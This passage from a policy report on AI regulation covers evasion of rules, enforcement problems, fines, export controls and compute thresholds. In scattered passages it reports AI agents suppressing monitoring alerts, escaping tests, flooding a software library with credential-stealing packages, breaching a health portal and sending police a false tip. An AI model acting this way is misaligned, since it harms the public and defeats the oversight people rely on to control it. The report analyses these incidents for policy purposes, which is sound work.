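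Even when research does move, the rule may still reduce the danger. Suppose a rule halves the pace of the work that stays, while 30 percent of the work moves abroad and continues at full speed. The total pace is then

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65

or 65 percent of what it was. If danger is proportional to the amount of work, the rule still reduces it by 35 percent, compared with 50 percent if nobody had moved. But suppose the work abroad is k times as dangerous as the same work at home. The total danger is then 0.35 + 0.3 × k, which exceeds the original level when k is more than about 2.2. So the disagreement is mostly about how much work would move and how much more careless the new hosts would be.

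### Users and developers who get around the rule

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block about four weeks later. Economists used the sudden loss of access to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about 50 percent less likely to release finished software in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and then recovered. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant fall.

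The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison and examines four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output didn't change significantly, though Italians resolved fewer bug reports and similar requests. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more code, and project owners accepted more of it. One explanation is that ChatGPT made mistakes that beginners were slow to notice.

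Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent. In their data, beginners gained the most productivity from ChatGPT.

So three analyses of one ban found a 50 percent fall in releases, no clear change in output, and a 6.4 percent fall in productivity. The 50 percent figure is the least reliable. It was the only significant result among eight tests (four measures in two groups of programmers) for the first two days. If the ban had no effect at all, the chance of at least one false alarm in eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would be

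1 − 0.95^8 = 0.34

or about one in three. The 6.4 percent figure is more useful for predicting the effect of a lasting rule, because it covers the whole ban. However, anything else that changed in Italy during those weeks could also have affected it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for attempts to get around the block. Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day, and by about 21 points on average over the week. The use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to a network that conceals users' addresses, rose by about 9 percent. These figures show that many Italians looked for a way around the ban, but they don't measure how many found one.

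Many had no need to evade it, because competing chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant were still legal. Switching would also be the easiest response for users to most American rules on developers. During the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5, for example, customers could turn to competing models. A rule that makes a safe model slower or more annoying to use may increase misuse if users switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

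Developers can evade rules too. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a 2023 essay, predicts that companies will present new and more dangerous models as slightly improved old ones to avoid costly approval. It compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing certified the MAX as a version of the 737, which regulators had first approved in 1967, and told airlines that pilots would need no new simulator training. Pilot manuals left out software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes killed 346 people.

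We can't tell from one disaster how common such relabelling is, but it would be easier for AI developers than it was for Boeing, because they modify their models constantly. Under SB 53, for example, a company might avoid a transparency report by calling a large change small. An official could check by running the same tests on the old and new versions.

### Careful developers slowed more than careless ones

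If officials rarely enforce a rule, it can give careless developers an advantage, because the burden falls mostly on those who comply. A careful developer runs every required test and waits for the results, while a careless one does the minimum and hopes that nobody checks.

Governments may also exempt themselves. Tabarrok points out that governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing to build nuclear weapons, and he expects the same with AI. The EU AI Act already excludes systems used only for military purposes. If military projects are the more dangerous ones, a rule that slows only civilian developers gives the more dangerous projects a relative advantage.

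The GDPR offers an indirect parallel. Regulators issued few fines in 2018 and didn't fine a website over its cookies, the small files that track visitors, until December 2020. Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that advertising prices fall by half without cookies. A website that strictly obeyed the law could therefore have lost income to less careful competitors for more than two years. The study by Johnson and colleagues measured averages, so it doesn't show how much the careful websites lost.

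### When regulating a race reduces danger

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts used a mathematical model to ask when a race between AI developers needs regulation. In a simplified version, two developers compete for one prize, and each either works safely or cuts corners. Cutting corners makes a developer s times as fast, but with probability r it causes a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

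The model measures gains per unit of time, because a developer that finishes sooner gets the prize sooner. If both work safely, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 of the prize in the time a safe race takes. If only one cuts corners, it always finishes first and expects s × (1 − r), while the safe developer gets nothing. If both cut corners, each expects half that amount. The table assumes that cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast.

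| Chance of disaster | Each developer's gain if both are safe | Gain from cutting corners against a safe rival | Each developer's gain if both cut corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each developer does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. But if both cut corners, each gets a payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both work safely. A rule that makes both work safely removes the danger and leaves both better off.

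When the chance is 20 percent, both developers cut corners and each gains 0.6, more than they would by working safely. For them, a rule would only delay the benefits. When the chance is 90 percent, cutting corners against a safe rival is not worth the risk, and safe work tends to spread without any rule.

The limits come from two comparisons. Developers as a group do better by working safely when 0.5 is more than s × (1 − r) / 2, or when r is above 1 − 1/s. The model assumes developers copy whoever is doing better, so safe work spreads by itself if it earns more on average against a mixture of safe and careless rivals. This happens when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). A rule helps the developers when r is between those two values, which are 33 and 78 percent in this example. The full model also includes smaller profits along the way, and the limits change when the prize is many years off.

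In this version, a disaster harms only the developers, which is unrealistic for AI. Suppose it also costs the public h times the value of the prize. A race in which both cut corners is then worth s × (1 − r − r × h) to everyone together, compared with 1 for a safe race. The safe race is better when

r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + h)

If the public would lose ten times the value of the prize, the limit falls from 33 percent to 3 percent. At a 20 percent risk, a rule that seemed only to delay benefits now prevents far more harm than it causes. The limit would rise again if the public also shared in the prize.

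The comments on Tabarrok's essay include a dispute about how much harm a delay would do. Matthew Barnett, a critic of strict controls, noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would help people now alive only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the threshold would be 0.07 points. Kokotajlo thinks a pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett doubts that any policy could achieve that, because he puts the whole risk at not much more than 10 percent.

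If a rule binds only one of the two developers in the race model, that developer works safely and gets nothing, because its careless rival wins. The chance of disaster is then the same as if the rival had raced alone. Real markets have room for more than one winner, so a real developer would lose less. Still, a mild rule that binds every serious competitor may prevent more harm than a strict rule that does not cover the most careless one.

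### Losing open models

The essay's last story is about a former developer of open models, whose weights anyone can download. A law requires a licence to train models using more than a certain amount of computing, and only companies that keep their weights private can meet the conditions. Everyone then has to buy AI from a few companies, which eventually produce more than half of all goods made in the United States.

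A law can have this effect without mentioning open models. Once the weights are public, even a rich developer can't withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them from removing the safeguards, so a law that requires any of these things effectively bans publishing the weights.

Open models are useful to safety researchers, who can examine and alter the weights directly. Small firms also adapt them to narrow tasks without a large company's permission. The fall in new apps after the GDPR is the nearest measured parallel, and it suggests the lost models would include some very useful ones. The loss could be greater for AI, because other people build on an open model. A high compute threshold would limit the damage, since researchers can do much of their work on smaller models.

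Some legislators would count this loss as a success, because they want to stop anyone from publishing a model that could help people make weapons. A drafter who shares that aim should write it into the bill, where people can debate it. A drafter who doesn't share it could require developers to test an open model before publication but not to monitor its users afterwards.

### A procedure for drafters

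A drafter can examine each clause in four steps before the vote.

1. Name the mechanism. Write one sentence that says who will change their behaviour and which words in the clause will make them do it.
2. Find the affected party's cheapest response. It is often not the one the drafter wants, so it helps to ask a lawyer or an engineer who would have to comply.
3. Choose an indicator that would reveal this response, and record its value before the rule takes effect.
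4. Set the date for checking, and decide in advance what result would justify changing the clause.

The studies of the GDPR and the Italian ban show why the last two steps matter. A week after the GDPR took effect, measurements of the market for website suppliers suggested that it had strengthened Google and Facebook. By December of that year, the same measurements showed almost no effect, so measuring on two dates is better than measuring on one. Choosing the indicator in advance also prevents people from trying several measures and reporting the one that supports their side.

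The incident-reporting clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, unlike California's law, covers a loss of control that hurts nobody. This gives a company a new reason not to look for such incidents, because it can't report one it hasn't noticed.

| Who is affected | Cheapest response | Indicator | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who fear bad publicity | Monitor models less closely, so that fewer incidents come to light | Share of known incidents that outsiders noticed first | One and two years after reporting starts |
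| Lawyers who fear a penalty | Report every minor fault | Share of reports that officials have read within a month | After six months |
| Teams that run risky experiments | Use models just below the compute threshold | Number of such experiments above and below the threshold | After one year |

The first row describes the most serious problem, because it would leave officials knowing less than before. Suppose outsiders were first to notice 2 of every 10 known incidents before the law. If they are first to notice 5 of the next 10, companies have probably started to look less carefully, since chance alone would produce 5 or more only about 3 percent of the time. If outsiders are first to notice 4, chance is a plausible explanation, because it would produce 4 or more about 12 percent of the time.

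The drafter could also change the clause now. US aviation officials generally don't penalise pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations, as long as there was no crime or accident. Congress could likewise protect companies that report incidents promptly and require them to keep monitoring records that an auditor can inspect. A company that stopped looking for incidents would then have gaps in its records. For the problem in the second row, reports could be sorted by severity so that officials read the serious ones first. For the third, the definition could cover experiments on any model that a frontier developer owns.

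### Effects that a drafter will still miss

Some side effects will go unnoticed because there is no comparison group. A federal law would cover every frontier developer in the country at once. The state laws start on different dates, but that doesn't help much because the same few companies operate in California, New York and Illinois and will probably follow one policy in all three.

Officials may also miss the most important losses, because they can count the models that companies withdraw but not the ones that nobody builds. Janßen and colleagues could estimate how many apps were missing only because hundreds of thousands had appeared every year before the law. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, so one competitor that never enters the market could matter a great deal without showing up in the statistics.

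Other events can hide a rule's side effects or look like them, as Google's purge of old apps did. An AI company might cut its safety team because of a new rule, a fall in revenue or a change of management, and it may not say which. An anonymous survey of safety staff before and after the rule would help, though employees don't always know why their managers made a decision.

Finally, some side effects take decades to develop. Solar power was far too expensive for large power plants when Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, so probably nobody asked in 1970 how the law would affect solar farms. An AI rule may similarly affect a way of building models that researchers have yet to invent.

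## Enforcing the rule at home and abroad

A company that breaks an AI rule is penalized only if a regulator notices the breach, can prove it and has authority over the company. These chances multiply, so if each is 50 percent, the company will be penalized for one breach in eight, and the penalty may still be too small to matter. Governments that have tried to enforce AI rules have had trouble at every stage.

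### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial software. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use such software to screen applicants or choose whom to promote have had to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and tell candidates about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit results in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

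The 14 audits found among the 267 employers don't give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers had to comply. The law covers software only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by producing a score that counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may not use such software. The study's term for this is "null compliance". If a fifth of the 267 employers used software that the law covers, about 26 percent of those employers complied. If four fifths did, the figure would be about 7 percent. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

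The published audits looked suspiciously good. Auditors divide the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the most selected group, and US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Employers may have been hiding worse results, since several auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Hiding a bad audit would make financial sense, because the largest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one that continues, while the audit could help rejected applicants win much more in a discrimination case.

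The city waited for complaints, though applicants rarely complain about software when they don't know it has rejected them. A city spokesperson told Columbia News Service that the city had received no complaints (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency responsible. City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. If a quarter of complaints reach the agency and it recognises one problem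 in 17, about 1.5 percent of valid complaints will lead to a finding. The true figure could be higher, because some of the 17 might not have been violations. But the city's check left out employers that had published no audit, which are the most likely to be breaking the law.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so it will probably keep missing employers that publish nothing.

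A drafter can avoid null compliance by requiring every employer above a certain size, including those that claim an exemption, to file a short statement. Officials would then have a list of claims to check. The same requirement would help with frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act's public registry would list the large developers it covers, but a company that claimed to have used just under 10^26 FLOP in training wouldn't have to show anyone its calculation.

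### Incidents that regulators don't hear about

Regulators can find AI developers more easily than employers that use hiring software, but the developers' incidents are no easier to find. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, incidents the law doesn't cover, or incidents it didn't notice.

OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face attack, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) discusses a May 2026 incident that the company did not report to them. In that incident, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, its agents also breached an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that breach.

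Developers of the most capable AI models could argue that the EU AI Act doesn't require them to report most hacking. They must report a "serious incident", defined as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

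Apart from the injury requirement, SB 53's definition is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. LawAI points out that public information doesn't confirm whether the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. When an incident qualifies, the developer has to send California only the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 gives the state no power to demand a technical investigation or a second report.

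In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had filed incident reports but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't detected the incident, so LawAI recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

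Insiders are another source of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announces a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for firms that build products on another company's model. These firms are a promising source because a customer that runs a model all day may notice misbehaviour that the developer has missed, and has less reason to hide it.

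### Enough people to prove a breach

A regulator that suspects a breach needs evidence, and most of it is on the developer's computers. In May 2026 the European Commission had no access to Anthropic's Mythos after four or five meetings with the company, although OpenAI had offered it access to a new hacking model, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute, which cannot fine anyone, had already tested Mythos, apparently because Anthropic was willing to work with its specialists.

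On 2 August the Commission gained powers to compel companies to cooperate. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model with outside experts and access to the source code. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a company that refuses either request can be fined.

Officials still have to evaluate the information they receive. The Commission's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but they also handle research funding, robotics and industrial policy, so only some of them can assess a frontier model. A panel of independent scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, advises the office.

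American capacity looks weaker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, grew out of an institute that Congress gave at most $10 million for 2024. By the summer of 2026, the center had lost Chris Fall and the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the center and gives nearly every duty to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it creates in a single line of its definitions.

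The Under Secretary would have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days, then license the verifiers, read every incident report and advise on emergency orders. The July text of the bill authorises no money for this and allows the Under Secretary only narrow fees, so the office would depend on whatever the Commerce Department could spare. Much of the 180 days would pass before it hired anyone. An earlier draft, which gave the work to the existing center, authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and support staff, $100 million would pay for 250.

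The Secretary of Commerce would also choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Sponsors could fix all of this with a page or two of text, and Trahan's rewrite may do so.

States have begun to hire too. In November 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year later his office sued OpenAI.

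### How large a fine has to be

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $95,000 a minute, so it earns $1 million in ten and a half minutes. The EU can fine a general-purpose AI developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the same developer, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. (The €15 million matters only to developers with less than €500 million in turnover.)

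The FRONTIER Act would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The table's last column assumes a 10 percent chance that the developer has to pay.

| Maximum penalty for one violation | Amount | Time the developer takes to earn it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, lasting a year | $547,500 | 6 minutes | $54,750 |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | $100,000 |
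| FRONTIER Act, lasting 30 days | $30 million | 5 hours | $3 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | $150 million |

A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine is larger than the cost of complying, so

smallest effective fine = cost of complying / chance of paying

Suppose proper monitoring of its agents would cost the developer $20 million. If the developer has a 10 percent chance of having to pay a fine for skipping it, the fine must exceed $200 million to make monitoring the less expensive choice. The EU's maximum fine is more than enough, but SB 53's would be too small even if the state caught every violation. At a 1 percent chance, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, more than the EU can impose on this developer. Better detection therefore allows smaller fines, so innocent companies lose less if a court makes a mistake.

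Regulators also seldom impose the maximum fine. The largest GDPR fine so far, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, was a little over a quarter of the maximum of 4 percent of revenue. But companies fear more than fines. A formal finding can drive away customers, and the Commission may restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which could cost a developer far more than 3 percent of one year's revenue.

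### The European Union's first cases

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two groups of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies were fairly easy to identify because anyone can check whether a summary has been published.

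The agent incidents are harder cases. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Both had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission has not fined either company.

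If the cases go ahead, the companies can dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A Commission official responded in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market.

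This answer suits the regulator but is awkward for a developer, which would learn only after an escape that it should already have been following the rules. In OpenAI's case, the Commission could also point to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model took part in the attack too, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident within the Act, and that a useful report must then cover every model that played a significant part.

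### California's case against OpenAI

California moved faster. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, followed it with a subpoena and sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. OpenAI had told his office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). That count includes incidents other than confirmed cyberattacks.

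Bonta's two claims against OpenAI rest on older laws, not SB 53. The first alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing, in violation of the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may explain the choice, and the older laws also offer stronger remedies. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

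He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, the total is only $400,000 if each of 80 incidents is one violation. But each misleading statement might count separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. If a law sets a fine per violation without defining a violation, a judge has to decide how to count them, and that decision can make the fine trivial or enormous.

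The state also had trouble getting evidence. In its complaint, it accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on any of this.

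OpenAI's reply points to a real difficulty with such suits, which, like liability in general, give developers a reason to disclose less. Some of the complaint's evidence comes from the company's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. LawAI suggests that the EU could counter this incentive by treating developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and by focusing on monitoring rather than punishing them.

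Politics could also have discouraged the suit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a smaller state might hesitate to sue a company that funded much of its budget.

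Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. On 12 November, four nonprofits instead used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the court to halt further development, which would be close to a training ban. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including a false tip that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

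The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, which should help the nonprofits. A judge may still be reluctant to stop five companies' research under a statute that doesn't mention AI.

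### Which government may enforce

Federal law can prevent a state from punishing a developer by preempting the state's own law. President Trump tried to limit state AI laws with Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court (Mondaq, 2026). The task force began work in January, but by about June the Commerce Department's list and related steps at two other agencies had stalled.

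An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a federal agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the power. Otherwise the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected when the Federal Communications Commission considered using its powers against state AI laws (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

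The July text of the FRONTIER Act would displace new state duties on frontier developers but give state attorneys general a part in enforcing the federal ones. Any of them could opt in, receive developers' reports and sue for penalties. This matters because the US Attorney General serves at the president's pleasure, and a president who disliked the law could leave it unenforced. Suppose the federal government would act on a given violation with a probability of 20 percent, and each of ten states with a probability of 10 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

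1 − 0.8 × 0.9^10 = 0.72

or 72 percent. In practice states often act together, so the gain would be smaller. The developer's side of the argument is that it might have to defend itself in several courts over the same mistake.

The bill would also preserve generally applicable state laws, so a suit like Bonta's could probably continue. OpenAI might argue that an order to change how it tests models amounts to a new duty about catastrophic risk, which the bill would forbid states to impose. At least eight other states were suing the company over ChatGPT's effects on users, and such consumer-protection claims look safer from preemption.

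The EU has little power over a developer with no sales or assets in Europe. It has more over an American company that wants European customers, but a large fine could lead the US to retaliate against European exports, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has more experience controlling AI abroad through chips than through rules on models. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Chips look easier to control than software because they are physical objects and a few companies make nearly all the best ones.

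Large numbers of AI chips have reached China anyway. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 140,000 together could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three weeks, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. Smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, however, which would leave only a small share able to work together on one run. The wide range also suggests that nobody can measure smuggling well enough to tell whether enforcement is improving.

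Enforcement can be slow even when officials have a suspect. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the department handed the case to the Justice Department. A Commerce Department spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

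On 29 October 2026 the newspaper reported that US intelligence officials had concluded a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to ship them American technology. The listing can stop future deliveries but doesn't recover chips already shipped.

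Lawmakers criticised Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, for not acting earlier, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to his family influenced him. Whatever they find, the Commerce Department has conflicting jobs, because it both promotes and restricts American exports. It would also administer most of the FRONTIER Act.

In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled there in 2024. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. Suppliers had not delivered any of the chips by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. Even so, a few licensing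 decisions could have mattered more than years of work against smugglers.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese developer can train a model on restricted chips by renting time on them from a data center in another country that bought them legally. The developer sends its instructions over the internet and downloads the finished weights. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, the download is about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A rule about shipping hardware doesn't cover this, because the chips stay in the data center.

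On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole. The rule will work only if data center operators know who is really renting from them. A customer can sign the contract through a company registered elsewhere, and an operator that earns money from the contract has little reason to ask who is behind it. Banks have similar duties to identify their customers, and they still handle large amounts of criminal money, even though they face far more inspectors and much larger fines than any cloud provider does.

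Operators have one advantage over banks, which is that they can concentrate on a small number of customers, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. A developer could divide the work among several operators, but that would make the run slower and more expensive because the chips have to exchange data constantly. A useful rule might therefore require checks only above a certain amount of rented computing. It might also make operators share their records with the department, so that officials could add up what one customer rents from different operators.

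Congress may go further. Some lawmakers want to attach a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the yearly defense bill. The act would permanently stop Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That would help against smuggling but not against remote rental, because customers can use rented chips without moving them from their reported location.

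### The effect on China's own chipmakers

Critics argue that export controls have helped the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Chinese developers who once bought from Nvidia turned to suppliers such as Huawei, which could spend the extra revenue on better chips. Huang has an interest in opposing the controls because Nvidia loses sales under them, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

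Supporters reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Its government set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators also told large companies to stop buying certain chips that Nvidia had designed for China, which suggests that the government wasn't mainly trying to replace chips it couldn't get.

Supporters also point to how few AI chips China could produce. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce, told Congress in June 2025 that he expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 that year. That is less than a quarter of the 880,000 chips his department later approved. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. These statements suggest that the controls limited Chinese developers at the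 time, but they don't settle what will happen over ten years, which would give a protected chip industry time to improve.

Nobody can observe how Huawei would have done without the chip ban, so both sides rely on guesses. The answer may depend most on separate controls on the machines that make advanced chips. If Chinese factories can't get those machines, Huawei can't produce many more chips even with new customers, and keeping out foreign chips leaves Chinese developers short of computing power. If the factories learn to do without the imported machines, the chip ban will mostly have given Huawei a large home market with less competition.

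## Revising the rule as AI changes

The US Commerce Department's October 2022 export controls covered only AI chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing speed and one on how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers versions that computed about as fast but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department dropped the data limit, so exporting those chips required a licence too. Officials could respond within a year because Congress had left such details to them. If the limits had been in a statute, Congress would have had to amend it.

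A compute threshold in an AI law needs revising over time, because ordinary models come to exceed it while better training methods let dangerous ones fall below it. Raising the threshold to exclude ordinary models lets more dangerous ones escape, and lowering it has the opposite effect. In comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California, LawAI warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete. It still supports using them, because governments have to draw similar lines in every other field.

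### Letting officials change the threshold

The main laws and bills differ in who may change the compute threshold and in which direction.

| Law or bill | Who may change the threshold | Direction | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up or down | Parliament or the member states can object |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Up or down | An ordinary vote |
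| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy | Up or down | Congress must approve |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Public comment and 180 days' notice |
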